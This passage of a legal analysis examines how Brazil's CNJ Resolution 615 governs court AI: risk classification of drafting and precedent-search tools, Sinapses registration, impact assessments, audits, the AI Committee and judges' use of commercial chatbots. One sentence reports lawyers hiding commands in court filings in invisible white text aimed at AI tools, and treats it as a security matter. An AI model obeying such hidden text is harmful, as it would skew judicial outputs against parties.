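The words "in the justification of judicial decisions" may leave a loophole. A judge could look at the score, decide to keep the defendant in custody and write reasons that never mention the score. Reading the ban to allow this would reward judges for hiding what influenced them, so the ban should cover any score a judge consults while deciding. A score that only helps a court's social workers choose whom to visit first is probably outside the ban. It would still be high-risk under HR1, because it profiles individuals.

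### When a draft judgment becomes high-risk

A tool that drafts full judgments is the hardest to classify because it seems to fit both the low-risk and high-risk lists. The draft is a "supporting text" for the judge, which is low-risk item LR4. But it also applies the law to the facts and names the winning party, which sounds like the "conclusive judgments" in high-risk item HR4.

Courts may not use private or external language models for high-risk purposes, but many of the tools they provide depend on models from Google or OpenAI. If drafting a judgment counts as high-risk under HR4, a court might have to replace the model or switch off the drafting function.

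There is a reasonable case for the low-risk label. LR4 refers to decisions on the merits, so it covers more than routine orders. When the Council approved the rules in February 2025, Itabira Online reported that they allowed generative AI to write draft decisions, which the judge would have to interpret, verify and review. Queiroz reported that the Rio de Janeiro judges' manual also accepts this use. Bandeira de Mello, who oversaw the drafting of the rules, promised that nobody would be judged by a robot. On this view, even a complete draft is only a supporting text until a judge adopts it.

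But the Council also allows high-risk tools, so its wish to permit AI drafts doesn't show that it considered all such drafts low-risk.

The ban in Article 10 is a strong argument against the broad reading of LR4. If "conclusive" meant that nobody could change the result, HR4 would have no purpose, because Article 10 already prohibits such tools. HR4 must therefore cover conclusions that a judge can reject. A draft ordering an airline to pay a passenger 6,000 reais contains such a conclusion, even if the judge later changes the amount to zero.

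The condition in LR4 is one way to separate the two. It requires the judge to settle the final text based on the judge's own instructions, "especially decisions on preliminary matters and substantive issues". Preliminary matters are procedural objections, such as a claim that the case is in the wrong court. The quoted phrase is ambiguous in both Portuguese and English. It could describe the documents that a tool may help to write or what the judge's instructions must cover.

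If it describes the instructions, the judge must decide the objections and the merits before the tool drafts the text. This is the better reading, because it leaves neither LR4 nor HR4 redundant. A judge who tells the tool to reject the objection, find the delay proven and award 5,000 reais is using it under LR4. A clerk who uploads the file and asks for a judgment is using it for an HR4 purpose, even if the two drafts are identical.

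Arandu Gabinete shows how easily a tool can be classed as high-risk. It is meant to organise the case file, carry out an initial analysis and propose a draft for the office to consider. Gusmão reports that human supervision is mandatory and that each team can customise the writing. Supervision satisfies part of the low-risk category LR4, but LR4 also requires the draft to follow the judge's decision on the merits, and customising the writing does not provide that decision. Unless the judge gives the tool the outcome before it produces a draft, the high-risk category HR4 seems the better fit.

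Repetitive cases are less clear. A judge may decide that a certain bank fee is unlawful and instruct the tool to apply that ruling to 500 suits. The ruling settles the legal question, but each suit still depends on whether the customer paid the fee. If staff check this and enter the answer, the tool is writing up a decision. If the tool finds the payment in the bank statements and concludes that the customer should win, it is applying the law to the facts.

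LR4 also requires the judge's instructions, but clerks often write the prompts. A judge can probably meet this condition by telling the clerk how to decide the case, as judges already do with human drafts. It is harder to see how a judge who first reads the case when the draft arrives would meet it.

LR5, which treats preparation for a high-risk task as low-risk, makes more sense for limited tasks such as extracting the dates of a delayed flight or putting the evidence in chronological order. A court might try to use it to avoid the problem by saying that the draft merely prepares for the judge's own conclusion. But almost any supporting tool prepares for something, so this reading would take most tasks off the high-risk list.

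Courts must consider a tool's potential uses, so they should treat a general drafting tool as high-risk if it can produce an outcome by itself. They would have a stronger case for the low-risk category LR4 if the tool produced no text until the judge had entered a ruling on each claim. This would take some time, but it would also give the court a record of who decided what. The AI Committee could settle the matter by adding this requirement to its risk criteria.

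### Tools that select what the judge reads

Barboza and Buss argue that decisive stages of judging escape control. Their argument fits search and grouping tools well, because these can shape a decision without writing any of it, and most of them are low-risk.

Suppose courts disagree on whether a bank may charge a particular fee. The bank files a 40-page defence and the customer files a two-page petition. A tool that searches for decisions similar to the whole file may return mostly cases that resemble the bank's arguments, because the bank supplied most of the text. The judge can then check every citation in the draft and still miss the line of cases that favours the customer. Assumpção's *A inteligência artificial na gestão do sistema de precedentes no Brasil* raises a related concern about the use of opaque AI to manage binding precedents, and connects it to the parties' right to understand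 what is happening.

The conditions on the low-risk list only partly answer the argument. LR1 requires a person to supervise, and a supervisor can remove an appeal that the tool put in the wrong group. But the supervisor would find it much harder to spot an appeal the tool left out, because that would mean searching the cases the tool did not select.

LR2 looks more promising because it requires that the tool not replace human evaluation of cases. If a clerk used to read 50 decisions and now reads only the five at the top of a list, the tool has arguably replaced the evaluation of the other 45. But a court could reply that the condition concerns the case before the judge, which the judge still evaluates. That is the more natural reading, and it leaves the selection of precedents largely to the tool.

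Courts must still review low-risk tools periodically, and Article 32 requires systems to let judges and staff examine the data and methods behind an output. A judge could therefore ask why a decision appeared in the results, but would need to search further to learn why another decision was missing.

Judges have never chosen everything they read. Legal advisers also select precedents, and nobody audits their searches. But gaps in an adviser's knowledge affect one office, while a fault in a shared search tool can affect every office in the court. The parties give the judge a second source when they cite cases that help them, but this is least likely to help someone with a weak lawyer.

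The power to reclassify tools is the best answer to Barboza and Buss, at least in theory. The Committee could move a search tool to the high-risk group or order an impact assessment without waiting for the Council to change the annex. Article 17 gives the Committee criteria for updating the lists, including low transparency, harm that is hard to reverse and effects on vulnerable groups. A tool that steers appeals towards suspension could meet several of them.

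The Committee may not hear about the tools that need reclassifying. A party who doesn't know that software ranked the precedents has no reason to ask for reclassification. According to the CNJ, the Committee noted in November 2025 that courts were making little use of Sinapses, so it could not rely on the platform to show which tools were in use. Barboza and Buss are therefore right that selection can escape strict control, although weak oversight is as much a cause as the wording of the lists.

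An impact assessment could test for missing precedents fairly cheaply. The court would take a few hundred closed cases, have experienced staff search for the relevant decisions by hand, and count how many the tool failed to return. It should report the results separately for individuals and for companies or public bodies, because a tool could score well overall even if most of the precedents it missed would have helped individuals.

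## Registering, assessing and auditing a court's AI system

Once a court has classified an AI tool as low-risk or high-risk, it must record the tool in Sinapses, the National Council of Justice's register of court AI. A high-risk tool requires far more work before and after launch.

| Step | High-risk tool | Low-risk tool |
|---|---|---|
| Registration on Sinapses | Before development starts | Before the tool goes into use |
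| Safeguards in Article 13 | All seven, before use | Not required |
| Impact assessment | Required, with a public summary | Only if the AI Committee orders one |
| Checks during use | Regular audits and continuous monitoring | Periodic review |
| Failures | Report within 72 hours | Report within 72 hours |

The entry for a low-risk tool, such as a transcription program, can be very short, and a court could complete it in an afternoon. The court states the tool's purpose and objectives, whether it built or bought the tool, and whether it worked with others.

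### From registration to launch

Suppose a state court wants a tool that proposes moral damages for passengers whose flights were delayed. Such a tool is high-risk, so it cannot use a private or external language model, and the court plans to train its own model on its past judgments.

The court can study feasibility first, but it must complete the Sinapses entry before development begins. It must notify the Council when the studies end, when development starts and when the tool goes into use. If a licence prevents the court from depositing code or data, it can list the components instead, with their versions and suppliers.

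Early registration is partly meant to prevent duplication. Resolution 615 discourages a court from building a tool that another court already has, and a court with the same idea could find the existing project in the catalogue before spending money on its own.

Before launch, the court must put the seven measures in Article 13 in place:

1. Training and test data that represent the people the tool will affect.
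2. A record of the automated sources and the degree of human supervision behind the results.
3. A plain-language explanation of the tool's objectives and intended results.
4. Plain-language documentation of how the tool works and how the court developed it.
5. Automatic records of the tool's operation, which the court can use to check accuracy and detect discrimination or misuse.
6. Measures to prevent discriminatory bias, along with policies on social responsibility and sustainability.
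7. Ways to explain the tool's results.

The first and last apply only where technically possible. This limit makes sense for explanations, since some models are hard to interpret. It is less convincing for data, because a court can check beforehand whether it has enough judgments from small towns. Data preparation also seems to be a weak point in practice. Only 34% of courts formally curate the data they use for AI, according to CNJ's *Ata n. 2429823* (2025), the minutes of an AI Committee meeting on 5 December 2025.

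Using representative data can also conflict with the duty to prevent bias. If judges have tended to award less to poorer passengers, a model trained on a representative sample of past judgments will do the same. The court would then have to correct the model's proposals or leave some judgments out of the training data, and explain the choice in its documentation.

The automatic records also help with security. Galf reported in June 2026 that lawyers had hidden commands in court filings, for example in white text that a person cannot see but an AI tool can read. If the damages tool logged its operations, the court could trace which proposals such a filing had affected.

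### Assessing the effect on rights

An accuracy test would measure how close the damages tool's proposals come to the amounts judges award. An algorithmic impact assessment covers the tool's effects on people's fundamental rights and how the court will prevent or reduce harm. The tool could predict awards very well and still fail the assessment if it proposed less for passengers without a lawyer than for those with one who had the same delay.

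The court could test for this by changing one detail at a time, such as the passenger's address, in a few hundred closed cases and checking whether the proposed amount changes. It could also ask judges to set damages in the same mock cases with and without the tool's proposal. If their awards moved sharply towards the proposal, their review would be a weaker safeguard than it looked.

Article 14 requires the AI Committee to set the technical requirements in advance, but doesn't itself prescribe these tests or any others. Without common requirements, a court could choose an easy method, and its results would be hard to compare with another court's.

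Where possible, the court should involve the public in preparing the assessment, particularly the Bar, prosecutors and public defenders. Public defenders represent people who cannot afford a lawyer, so they may know about problems that the court's data doesn't show. But the resolution allows participation "in a simplified manner", so a court could probably comply by holding one short meeting.

The court must publish the findings and any corrective action on Sinapses in a form the public can understand. Article 24 calls for a public summary and lets the court leave out sensitive, confidential or proprietary data. A useful summary would still give results for each group of passengers, since these don't reveal anyone's identity or the model's code.

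The resolution is vague about when the first assessment is due. Article 13 expressly requires its safeguards before launch, while Article 14 describes a continuous process and gives no starting date. The better reading is that some assessment must come before launch, because Article 5 requires courts to check compatibility with fundamental rights at every stage, including development. A court might still argue from Article 14 that it can launch first and assess later.

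### Audits, failures and withdrawal

Once the tool is in use, the court must audit it regularly and monitor it continuously. Under Article 41, the Committee sets the audit method, which covers risks, safeguards and documentation. Monitoring consists of simpler, routine checks. The resolution doesn't fix an interval for audits, though the Committee can set a minimum frequency.

Auditors don't need unrestricted access to the source code. They can still run test cases through the tool and compare the results, but finding the cause of a bad result is harder without the code or the training data.

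The court must also publish an accountability report that names the people responsible and gives the costs, the intended results and the actual results. Either the court or the Committee can choose to have an outside audit of this report. The Bar, public defenders, prosecutors and government lawyers can see the audit and monitoring reports.

Each new phase or significant version of a high-risk tool requires an update to its Sinapses entry. The court must keep a copy of the data behind each relevant version so that auditors can examine it later. If storage becomes unmanageable, the court may delete a dataset one year after replacing it. Litigation can last longer than that, so when a passenger challenges an award on appeal, the data needed to reconstruct how the tool arrived at its proposal may be gone.

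Suppose an update causes the tool to read ten-hour delays as one-hour delays, and it starts proposing far too little. If staff discover this at nine on Monday morning, the court must report it to the Committee by nine on Thursday morning, describing the incident, its causes and the corrective measures. Three days may not be enough to find the cause of a software fault, and Article 42 does not provide for a preliminary report followed by a fuller one.

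The 72 hours start when the court identifies the problem, so a court that rarely checks its tools will have few deadlines to meet. A low number of reports could mean either that the tools work well or that nobody is checking them. The definition of an adverse event covers harm to system operations, data security or service delivery, but doesn't mention harm to a party's rights. Underpaying passengers should count as a failure of service delivery, although a court could dispute that if the software had run without interruption.

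The Committee reviews the report and may recommend corrections. Article 42 doesn't require anyone to publish the report or notify the passengers.

If the court finds discriminatory bias, it must correct, suspend or withdraw the tool. If it cannot remove the bias, Article 8 requires it to discontinue the tool, cancel the project's registration and write a report giving its reasons. The resolution allows independent reviewers to study the report but doesn't require it. The Council may remove a discontinued tool from its public list if it announces and justifies the removal. The Council would do better to keep the entry and mark the tool as withdrawn, since people with old judgments may still need to know that it existed.

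### The AI Committee

The Committee has powers over risk classification and also sets the audit methods and the rules for Sinapses. Every year it must publish a report on audits, impact assessments and the state of generative AI in the courts.

The voting members come from the Council, its staff, the courts and the judges' schools, or are nominated by judges' associations. The Bar, prosecutors, public defenders and civil society have seats but can only speak, not vote. The original text provided for 14 full members. If each category other than the Council's own members divides evenly between full members and alternates, ten of the 14 could vote.

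In March 2026, CNJ's *Resolução nº 674* gave the Council a third seat on the Committee and reserved one of the three for the member responsible for the Council's handling of personal data. It also dropped the fixed total of members and alternates. The amendment seems to have formalised an existing arrangement, because three Council members had already attended the Committee's first meeting on 30 September 2025, according to the CNJ's published minutes. The change adds a vote for someone with data protection duties but gives none to the outside members.

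The internal rules in CNJ's *Portaria Presidência nº 166* of 23 April 2026 give the outside members some influence. Any member can propose a public hearing, a public consultation or a working group. The Committee's president can also appoint a non-voting member as rapporteur, who studies a matter and drafts the proposal for a vote. A voting member must then review the draft. So a public defender could draft a proposal to reclassify a tool and argue for it, but the voting members could still reject it.

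The rules also make it harder to tighten controls than to relax them. Most decisions need a simple majority of the voting members present. Raising a tool's risk level, or ordering an impact assessment that restricts a court's autonomy, needs an absolute majority of all voting members. Lowering the risk level is not a listed exception, so it needs only a simple majority. If there are now 11 voting members, six could hold a meeting and four of them could lower a tool's risk level, but all six would have to agree to raise it.

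This protects courts from a few people imposing new duties on them at a poorly attended meeting. But a mistaken low rating does more harm than a mistaken high one, because it removes both the safeguards and the impact assessment. Requiring the same majority for both decisions would make more sense.

The Committee's president can dismiss a request that is plainly outside its powers or too unclear to understand. If the request comes from the Bar, prosecutors, public defenders or a federal public body, the Committee itself must decide whether to dismiss it. The safest route for a lawyer who suspects that a court has misclassified a tool is therefore to persuade the Bar to file the request. Once the president assigns the matter to a rapporteur, the rapporteur has 30 days to make a proposal, and this deadline can be extended once by another 30 days.

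Under Article 40, the Committee's monitoring is not disciplinary. The Committee can set a deadline for a court to correct a problem and report non-compliance to the competent authority, but it cannot punish a judge. This is probably because the judicial oversight offices and the full Council already have that power, along with procedures for hearing an accused judge's defence. Courts may also report failures more readily to a body that cannot punish them.

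However, a court that misses the Committee's deadline doesn't face an automatic penalty. Courts can fill part of this gap with their own rules. The state court of Amazonas did so on 28 July 2026, when its 26 appellate judges approved a resolution on AI. Waldick Júnior (2026) reports in *Uso de IA na justiça do Amazonas precisará ser declarado* that judges and staff who fail to declare certain uses of AI can receive a warning or face disciplinary proceedings.

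The Committee's capacity may be a bigger problem than its powers. Its members are unpaid and keep their normal jobs, yet they are expected to write national standards, study petitions, review failures and oversee well over a hundred projects. The executive secretariat provides support, but the Committee will probably have to rely on what courts choose to enter on Sinapses.

### What courts had done by late 2025

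The best evidence on compliance is the CNJ's November 2025 survey of 157 projects, four months before the deadline for existing systems. The survey relied on the courts' own reports.

| Question | Answers, by number of projects |
|---|---|
| Is the project on Sinapses? | Yes 51; soon 42; no plan to register 21; incompatible or not applicable 24 |
| What is its risk level? | Low 108; high 6; medium 1; not assessed 40; unknown 2 |
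| Does it comply with Resolution 615? | Fully 56; adapting 40; not assessed 61 |

The answers on Sinapses cover only 138 of the 157 projects. The Committee's December minutes put the number of registered projects slightly higher, at 55, but that is still only about a third of the total. The 21 projects that courts had no plan to register are more worrying, because Article 24 doesn't let courts opt out of registration. One court also reported a "medium" risk level, which doesn't exist in the resolution.

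A total of six high-risk projects looks low, given that 52 of the 157 mainly support judicial work directly, for example by preparing drafts. Many of these may be low-risk, since a tool that summarises a file or drafts a routine order doesn't decide anything. But if a tool that proposes the outcome of a case is high-risk, as the resolution's list suggests, some courts have probably misclassified drafting tools.

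Only two projects had an algorithmic impact assessment among their documents, so at least four of the six high-risk projects had none. Thirty-one projects had no formal documentation, so an auditor would have had to start by asking staff how the tool worked.

These figures show that much was left to do, but they don't prove that courts broke the rules, because the deadline had not yet passed. Courts could confirm full compliance for just 36% of projects, and the Committee had started work less than six months before the deadline.

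The design of Sinapses may explain some of the poor take-up. The Council defines it as a platform for storing, testing, training, distributing and auditing models. A court can upload a classifier it has built, but it has no model to upload if its tool sends prompts to a model on a company's servers. The resolution lets courts list such components instead, but 24 projects still appeared as incompatible or not applicable.

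The Committee's answer is "Sinapses 2.0", which would hold documents and collect data on the systems that courts build, buy or share, and on how each court governs AI. Courts would update their entries continuously, so the Council would no longer need annual surveys. The project had a technical team and a budget by December 2025. Its success will depend on whether courts fill in the new forms more reliably than they did the old ones.

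Lawyers and researchers also need to see the entries. Article 25 requires the Council to publish a list of court AI tools with a plain description and risk level for each. The survey report gives only totals, so a lawyer cannot tell from it which six systems are high-risk. Users request access to the Sinapses tool itself through a form, according to CNJ's *Plataforma Sinapses / Inteligência Artificial*. A full public list would let outsiders check the risk levels. IDP's *Mapeando riscos da IA no Poder Judiciário Brasileiro* did something similar before the Council adopted the resolution, sorting court projects by the risk levels in the draft.

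There is little evidence from after March 2026. The labour court in Rio Grande do Sul was still discussing how to classify its tools in May, and Amazonas approved its AI rules in July. Two courts are too few to establish a national rate, but they show that the work continued well past the deadline.

It is unconfirmed whether the Committee has published its first annual report or the technical requirements for impact assessments, whether any high-risk system has a completed audit or a public impact summary, and how many adverse-event reports there have been. The Council could measure progress most simply by repeating its 2025 survey with the same questions and naming the projects this time.

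### Can the judiciary supervise itself?

Judges wrote many of these rules, courts classify their own tools, and a committee checks the results without giving its outside representatives a vote. Brochado and Soares (October 2026), in *A transparência no uso de IA generativa pelo Judiciário*, link impact assessments to the limits of this self-regulation. This makes sense because a court has the same conflict of interest when it assesses its own tool as when it classifies it.

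Monteiro and Lins, in *Algorithmic Governance in the Judiciary*, worry that Resolution 615 lacks robust, binding technical structures to support it. Putting outsiders on the Committee wouldn't solve this by itself, because even honest and careful judges would struggle to supervise AI without both a common test for bias and staff who could run it.

The main reply is that courts must be independent of the other branches of government. If a government agency could order courts to change a tool that finds precedents in pension cases, the government would have some control over how courts handle claims against it, even without contacting a judge. The system also already has some outside input, because the prosecutors, lawyers and citizens on the full Council can vote when it reviews the Committee's decisions.

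The internal rules also apply the recusal provisions of the federal law on administrative procedure, so a Committee member with a direct or indirect interest in a matter should stand aside. This is most useful when a member helped build the tool under review. It does little about the interest all courts share in faster decisions.

Judicial independence is a good argument against control by the executive, but it doesn't justify every feature of the current system. An independent laboratory could test the damages tool for bias and publish its results without telling any judge how to decide a case. Giving the outside members votes wouldn't threaten judicial independence either, because on the count above, the Bar, prosecutors, public defenders and civil society would have only four votes out of 15. But they could make it harder for a narrow majority to lower a tool's risk level.

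A practical compromise would be to require an outside audit of every high-risk system before launch and after major updates. The Committee, rather than the court, could choose the auditor. With only six declared high-risk systems in 2025, the cost should be manageable. The requirement might give courts another reason to label tools as low-risk, so the auditor would also need to check a sample of those tools.

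### The national AI bill

Bill 2338/2023 would regulate AI across the Brazilian economy and public sector. The Senate approved it on 10 December 2024 and sent it to the Chamber of Deputies. Its status there as of December 2026 is unconfirmed, and deputies may have changed the text, so what follows concerns the Senate's version.

That version treats court AI as high-risk if it helps judicial authorities investigate facts or apply the law and there is a risk to individual freedoms or the democratic rule of law. It excludes systems that support administrative work. The damages tool might or might not count as high-risk, because it applies the law to individual claims, but those claims are usually for a few thousand reais.

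The biggest change for courts would be that a statute would impose some of their duties. People affected by high-risk systems would have legal rights to an explanation, to contest a result and to human review, and they could rely on an act of Congress instead of the Council's rules. The statute would also weaken the objection that the Council created duties without a basis in law, at least where it overlaps with the Council's rules.

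Courts would still need detailed rules on matters such as Sinapses and clerks' use of AI. Under Article 44 of Resolution 615, other laws already apply alongside the resolution. The National Council of Justice would have to revise any provision that conflicted with the statute.

Supervision would be harder to settle. The Senate's text puts the national data protection authority, a federal agency, in charge of coordinating AI regulation. Extending that role to courts' high-risk tools would provide the outside check the present system lacks, but it would also involve the executive branch in supervising the courts. Congress could avoid much of that conflict by letting the agency set general testing standards while the Council enforced them in the courts.

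## Using commercial chatbots for court work

Courts must register and assess the AI tools they build or buy. Those duties hardly apply when a judge opens ChatGPT in a browser and pastes in part of a case file, so the National Council of Justice wrote separate rules for such use. Under Article 19 of Resolution 615, judges and staff may use language models available on the internet to support case management and decision-making. Courts should preferably provide these tools and monitor access to them.

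Judges and staff may take out a private subscription to a commercial chatbot, or open a free account, only when their court doesn't offer a tool "specifically trained and tailored for use in the Judiciary".

It isn't clear how often this exception applies. Every court can now adopt the national drafting tool APOIA, so on a strict reading no court lacks a tool, though a court that has never given its judges access to APOIA has hardly offered it to them. APOIA also runs on general models, so it is open to dispute whether it is "specifically trained". Article 19 has no transition period for judges who already have a chatbot subscription when their court launches its own tool, so the natural reading is that they must switch.

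### The conditions

Private use has to meet five conditions:

1. The user has completed specific training on the limits, risks and proper use of language models.
2. The tool only supports the judge, who must verify its output and stays fully responsible for the decision.
3. The company follows data protection and intellectual property law. Without express authorisation, it may not use court data, or anything it infers from them, to train or improve its models or for any other purpose.
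4. The user doesn't give the tool sealed or confidential material, unless someone has anonymised it first or other measures protect it effectively.
5. The user doesn't use the tool for prohibited or high-risk purposes.

Ferrari took two training courses, each lasting several days, from 8 a.m. to 6 p.m. But the resolution sets no minimum hours and requires no exam. According to CNJ's minutes, the AI Committee backed a three-stage course in November 2025, from basic awareness to practical use, but only as guidance that the judges' schools could adapt. A judge who has watched a short online introduction could therefore claim to meet the same training condition as Ferrari.

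The third condition is about the company's conduct, but the judge has to make sure it is met. A judge with an individual subscription can't negotiate with OpenAI or Google, and can only read the plan's terms, turn off training on chats if the plan allows it, and choose another service if it doesn't. Companies also change their terms, so one check isn't enough.

The AI Committee could do this work once for everyone, because Article 16 lets it assess commercial tools, free or paid, and ban or limit those that break the conditions or seem likely to. For example, it could restrict a chatbot to low-risk tasks and lift the restriction if the company improved its terms. Whether the Committee has published any such assessment is unconfirmed.

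Personal data in open cases have less protection than sealed files. Brazilian proceedings are generally public, but Ferrari points out that the files routinely contain details of people's health, finances and families. For example, the file in a public disability pension case can include a psychiatrist's report. Article 30 prohibits sharing court data with a service that trains on them, unless the court first anonymises the data or pseudonymises them by replacing names and other identifiers with codes that someone with the key can reverse. If the service doesn't train on users' data, the clerk has to work out what the general data protection law allows.

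Monteiro and Lins propose that courts should generally give AI systems only the public parts of a file, and no sensitive data that hasn't been anonymised. This limit would be easier to teach than the current mix of rules, though a clerk would still have to find the sensitive passages.

### The report to the judicial oversight office

A judge who uses a private tool must periodically report this to the local judicial oversight office. Judges and managers must also report their team's use, including a clerk's use of ChatGPT. The office combines the reports and sends them to the AI Committee, which should use them for the Council's public list of court AI tools.

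The resolution doesn't set how often these reports are due or what they must contain. "This office uses ChatGPT" might be enough, even though it leaves out which ChatGPT plan the office has, what the staff use it for and whether they upload sealed files. The oversight office also disciplines judges, so a judge who is unsure about the rules has a reason not to report.

The reporting duty also applies only to private use that Article 19 permits because the court has no suitable tool. A clerk who uses ChatGPT when the court has a suitable tool is outside that permission. The clerk should stop, but because the duty doesn't cover this use, the reports are likely to miss the use that most needs attention.

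There is little evidence of what the reports have led to. The minutes of the Committee's November 2025 meeting, held less than four months after the rules took effect, cover training, Sinapses and the survey of court projects, but don't mention private tools. A year later, the Rio de Janeiro judges' school repeated the reporting duty in its manual, but Queiroz notes that the manual doesn't identify the commercial platforms judges use or the companies that process the data.

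### What courts must put in their contracts

A court that buys access for hundreds of judges can demand terms that a single subscriber can't. Article 20 and several related provisions list what the court must ask for.

| Issue | Private subscription under Article 19 | Contract with a court |
|---|---|---|
| Reuse of court data | Only with express authorisation | Only with express authorisation, and the court must monitor compliance |
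| Chat history | Not mentioned | The system must offer options such as not storing it or deleting it |
| Security | Not mentioned | The company must show that it follows current standards, and may have to accept outside audits |
| Documentation | Not mentioned | The company must keep it up to date and provide references where available |
| Brazilian law and court orders | The company must follow data protection and intellectual property law | The company must also obey Brazilian court decisions, or face penalties and possible termination |
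| Sealed files and high-risk uses | Same bans | Same bans |

Article 28 also requires cloud services, at a minimum, to comply with data protection law, hold international security certificates, use strong encryption, and be open about how they keep and delete data. It covers cloud services "within the Judiciary", so it seems to apply to private subscriptions too. A court can ask a supplier for its certificates, but a judge with a monthly plan has to rely on the company's website for this information.

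The resolution requires companies to be open about how long they keep court data, but it sets no maximum period. It also doesn't require them to process the data in Brazil. Queiroz finds the same gaps in the Rio manual, which doesn't cover retention, location or transfers abroad.

FENAJUD (2024), a federation of court workers, had asked for a much stricter rule that would keep sensitive or strategic data from transnational companies with clear economic, political or geopolitical interests in Brazil. The Council mentioned threats to sovereignty in the preamble but didn't adopt the ban. The ban would have affected many court-provided tools as well as private subscriptions, because those tools also depend on foreign models.

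### An example: summarising a sealed family case

Suppose a judge has a 400-page custody file and wants a three-page summary from a chatbot she pays for herself. The Code of Civil Procedure seals custody cases. Before she uploads anything, she should:

1. Confirm that her court doesn't offer a suitable tool, including APOIA. If it does, she should use that one.
2. Confirm that she has completed the training, along with any clerk who will handle the file.
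3. Limit the request to a summary, which is low-risk. Asking which parent is more credible or who should get custody would be high-risk, so the private tool is ruled out.
4. Check whether the company trains on her chats, how long it keeps them and who can read them.
5. Anonymise the file, then read the result for remaining clues.

The last step, anonymisation, takes most of the work. The resolution requires it "at the source", before the data reach the AI tool, so the user can't ask the chatbot to remove the names. The user needs software that runs under the court's control. It should remove names, taxpayer numbers, addresses, telephone numbers, dates of birth and the case number.

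Removing names may not be enough to hide a person's identity. For example, a statement in the file might read, "Marina Lopes, the only paediatrician in Vila Serena, says that her son Davi broke his arm on the day the bridge collapsed." After the software removes the names, it would read, "[Mother], the only paediatrician in [town], says that [child] broke his arm on the day the bridge collapsed." A reader could find the town by searching the news for the bridge collapse, and then identify the mother as its only paediatrician.

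Article 30 covers this problem because it requires the removal of indirect as well as direct links to a person. The judge could change "the only paediatrician" to "a health professional" and replace dates with numbered days, so that the accident happens on day 41. This would keep the order of events, which may matter if the parents dispute who was looking after the child. A rare illness is harder to generalise, because it can identify a child but may also be the reason the parents disagree about custody. Scanned letterheads, photographs and file names can also reveal a family, and software that only reads text may miss them.

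Taken literally, the definition might make it impossible to anonymise any pending case, since the court still has the original file and can always match it to the anonymised version. The general data protection law uses a more workable test, based on whether someone could identify the person by reasonable technical means. For the custody file, the judge should ask whether the company, or anyone who obtained the text from it, could identify the family.

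She could also leave the file as it is and rely on the exception for "technical and procedural measures" that protect the data effectively. The resolution doesn't list which measures are enough. The clearest case would be an open model running on the court's own computers, because no data leaves the court. An ordinary chatbot account with training switched off is a much weaker case because the company still receives the whole file, so a careful judge wouldn't upload a custody case to one on that basis.

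If she later notices that she uploaded a page with the child's name, the Rio manual advises her to stop uploading, tell the responsible unit of the court at once, record what happened and avoid sharing the documents further. Deleting the chat doesn't guarantee that the company will delete the data. The court may also have to report the leak to the AI Committee within 72 hours.

Even if nothing goes wrong, she still has to check the summary against the file and include the tool in her report to the oversight office. With good anonymisation software, using the tool may be worth the trouble for a 400-page file, but it would probably be quicker to read a 40-page file herself.

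### What judges and clerks do in practice

In June 2026, Galf interviewed judges and their assistants for the newspaper Folha de S.Paulo. Guilherme Madeira Dezem, a state judge in São Paulo, subscribes to Claude and uses it much as the rules seem to intend. He reads and decides the case, then has Claude write a draft based on one of his earlier texts, and reviews the result. For sealed cases, he removes personal data with his court's anonymisation tool. He would still prefer a good AI tool built by the court.

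Corcioli Filho, the São Paulo judge who planned his new court's workflow around AI, had his whole team adopt Gemini. He wrote a general prompt that lists the points to analyse in different types of case and the positions he usually takes. In complex cases, he does a first analysis himself and then guides the AI. In repetitive ones, he sometimes enters only the general prompt, and he and his staff check the result against the case file.

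It is debatable whether a prompt containing a judge's usual positions amounts to instructions on how to decide a particular case. If it doesn't, the drafting is probably high-risk, and using a private tool for it breaks the rules.

Fabiana Alves Rodrigues, a federal judge in Guarulhos, encourages her staff to avoid AI. If they use it, they have to tell her what for. She knows each person's weak points and where to look for mistakes, but an AI text can look good even when its content is invented. She also needs to know about a clerk's private tool to report it to the oversight office.

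The clearest departure from the rules comes from Minas Gerais. An assistant to a judge in the interior of the state told Galf, on condition of anonymity, that the judge's office still used private tools such as ChatGPT after the state court launched its own AI assistant, and didn't declare it. The court's tool can summarise documents and produce drafts, and is connected to the court's case files. Rafael Niepce, who heads the court's AI committee, says the tool records which judge used it, in which case and with what prompts.

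One anonymous account can't show how common this is. Motta cites Council data in which only 5.5% of judges systematically disclose their AI use, but that figure isn't limited to private tools, so it doesn't measure how many people break the reporting rule. The interview does show that providing a tool isn't enough to make an office use it. The assistant's colleagues may prefer ChatGPT out of habit or because they think it writes better, and some people may prefer a tool that doesn't show the court their prompts.

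### Conditions or a ban

In a case filed with the CNJ in 2023, someone challenged the use of ChatGPT to write judicial decisions. The CNJ dismissed the challenge because it didn't identify a specific administrative act and because a working group was already studying the subject.

Ferrari explains why the Council later allowed chatbots under conditions instead of banning them. Judges had subscribed to chatbots for personal use, found them useful and begun to use them in their cases. The judges' schools were already teaching them how. A ban risked wasting that experience, and courts would have struggled to detect a skilled user who ignored it.

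The difficulty of detecting chatbot use is an argument against the conditions as well as against a ban, because a court that can't tell whether a clerk used ChatGPT also can't tell whether the clerk anonymised the file first. Minas Gerais is already a small test of a ban. Its court doesn't allow private tools where it offers a suitable one, but at least one office kept using them.

Ferrari also argues that the rules steer judges towards court-provided tools, because the resolution makes judges fully liable when they use private tools and has no equivalent rule for institutional ones. This is wrong for the systems that courts buy, because Article 20 repeats the rule for them in almost the same words. A judge who switches from a private chatbot to one the court has bought is just as responsible for the decision, so the incentive to switch has to come from the tool being better or easier to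 use.

Allowing chatbots under conditions still seems better than a general ban, mainly because it helps people who want to follow the rules. Madeira Dezem can use his court's anonymisation tool and discuss his routine openly with a newspaper. Under a ban, some judges like him would stop, but others would continue in secret, with less training and nobody to ask when something went wrong.

Sealed files are different because a court can't undo a leak of a family's details, and even a careful judge can miss a clue like the bridge. Using individual subscriptions for these files also brings little benefit, since a court that has secure anonymisation software could often give its judges access to APOIA. The Council could reasonably ban sealed files from individual subscriptions altogether and keep the current conditions for everything else.

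The Council could also make honest reporting easier. It could provide a short standard form for listing the tool, the plan, the tasks and the safeguards. If judges and staff declared past use by a set date, it could exempt them from discipline for failing to report it earlier. The Minas Gerais court would then have a better chance of learning why some of its offices prefer ChatGPT, and could use what it learned to improve its own tool.

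## Reviewing an AI draft before a judge signs it

A judge must review an AI draft before signing it, whether the draft comes from a court-provided tool or a private subscription. Resolution 615 spreads this duty over several articles but sets no standard for how thorough the review must be. Each judge therefore largely decides how closely to check a draft, and the average judge closes almost ten cases per working day.

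### What the judge has to do

The National Council of Justice sets out the main requirements in Articles 3, 19, 20 and 32 to 34.

| Article | Requirement |
|---|---|
| 3 | People supervise AI effectively and periodically, to a degree that suits the risk |
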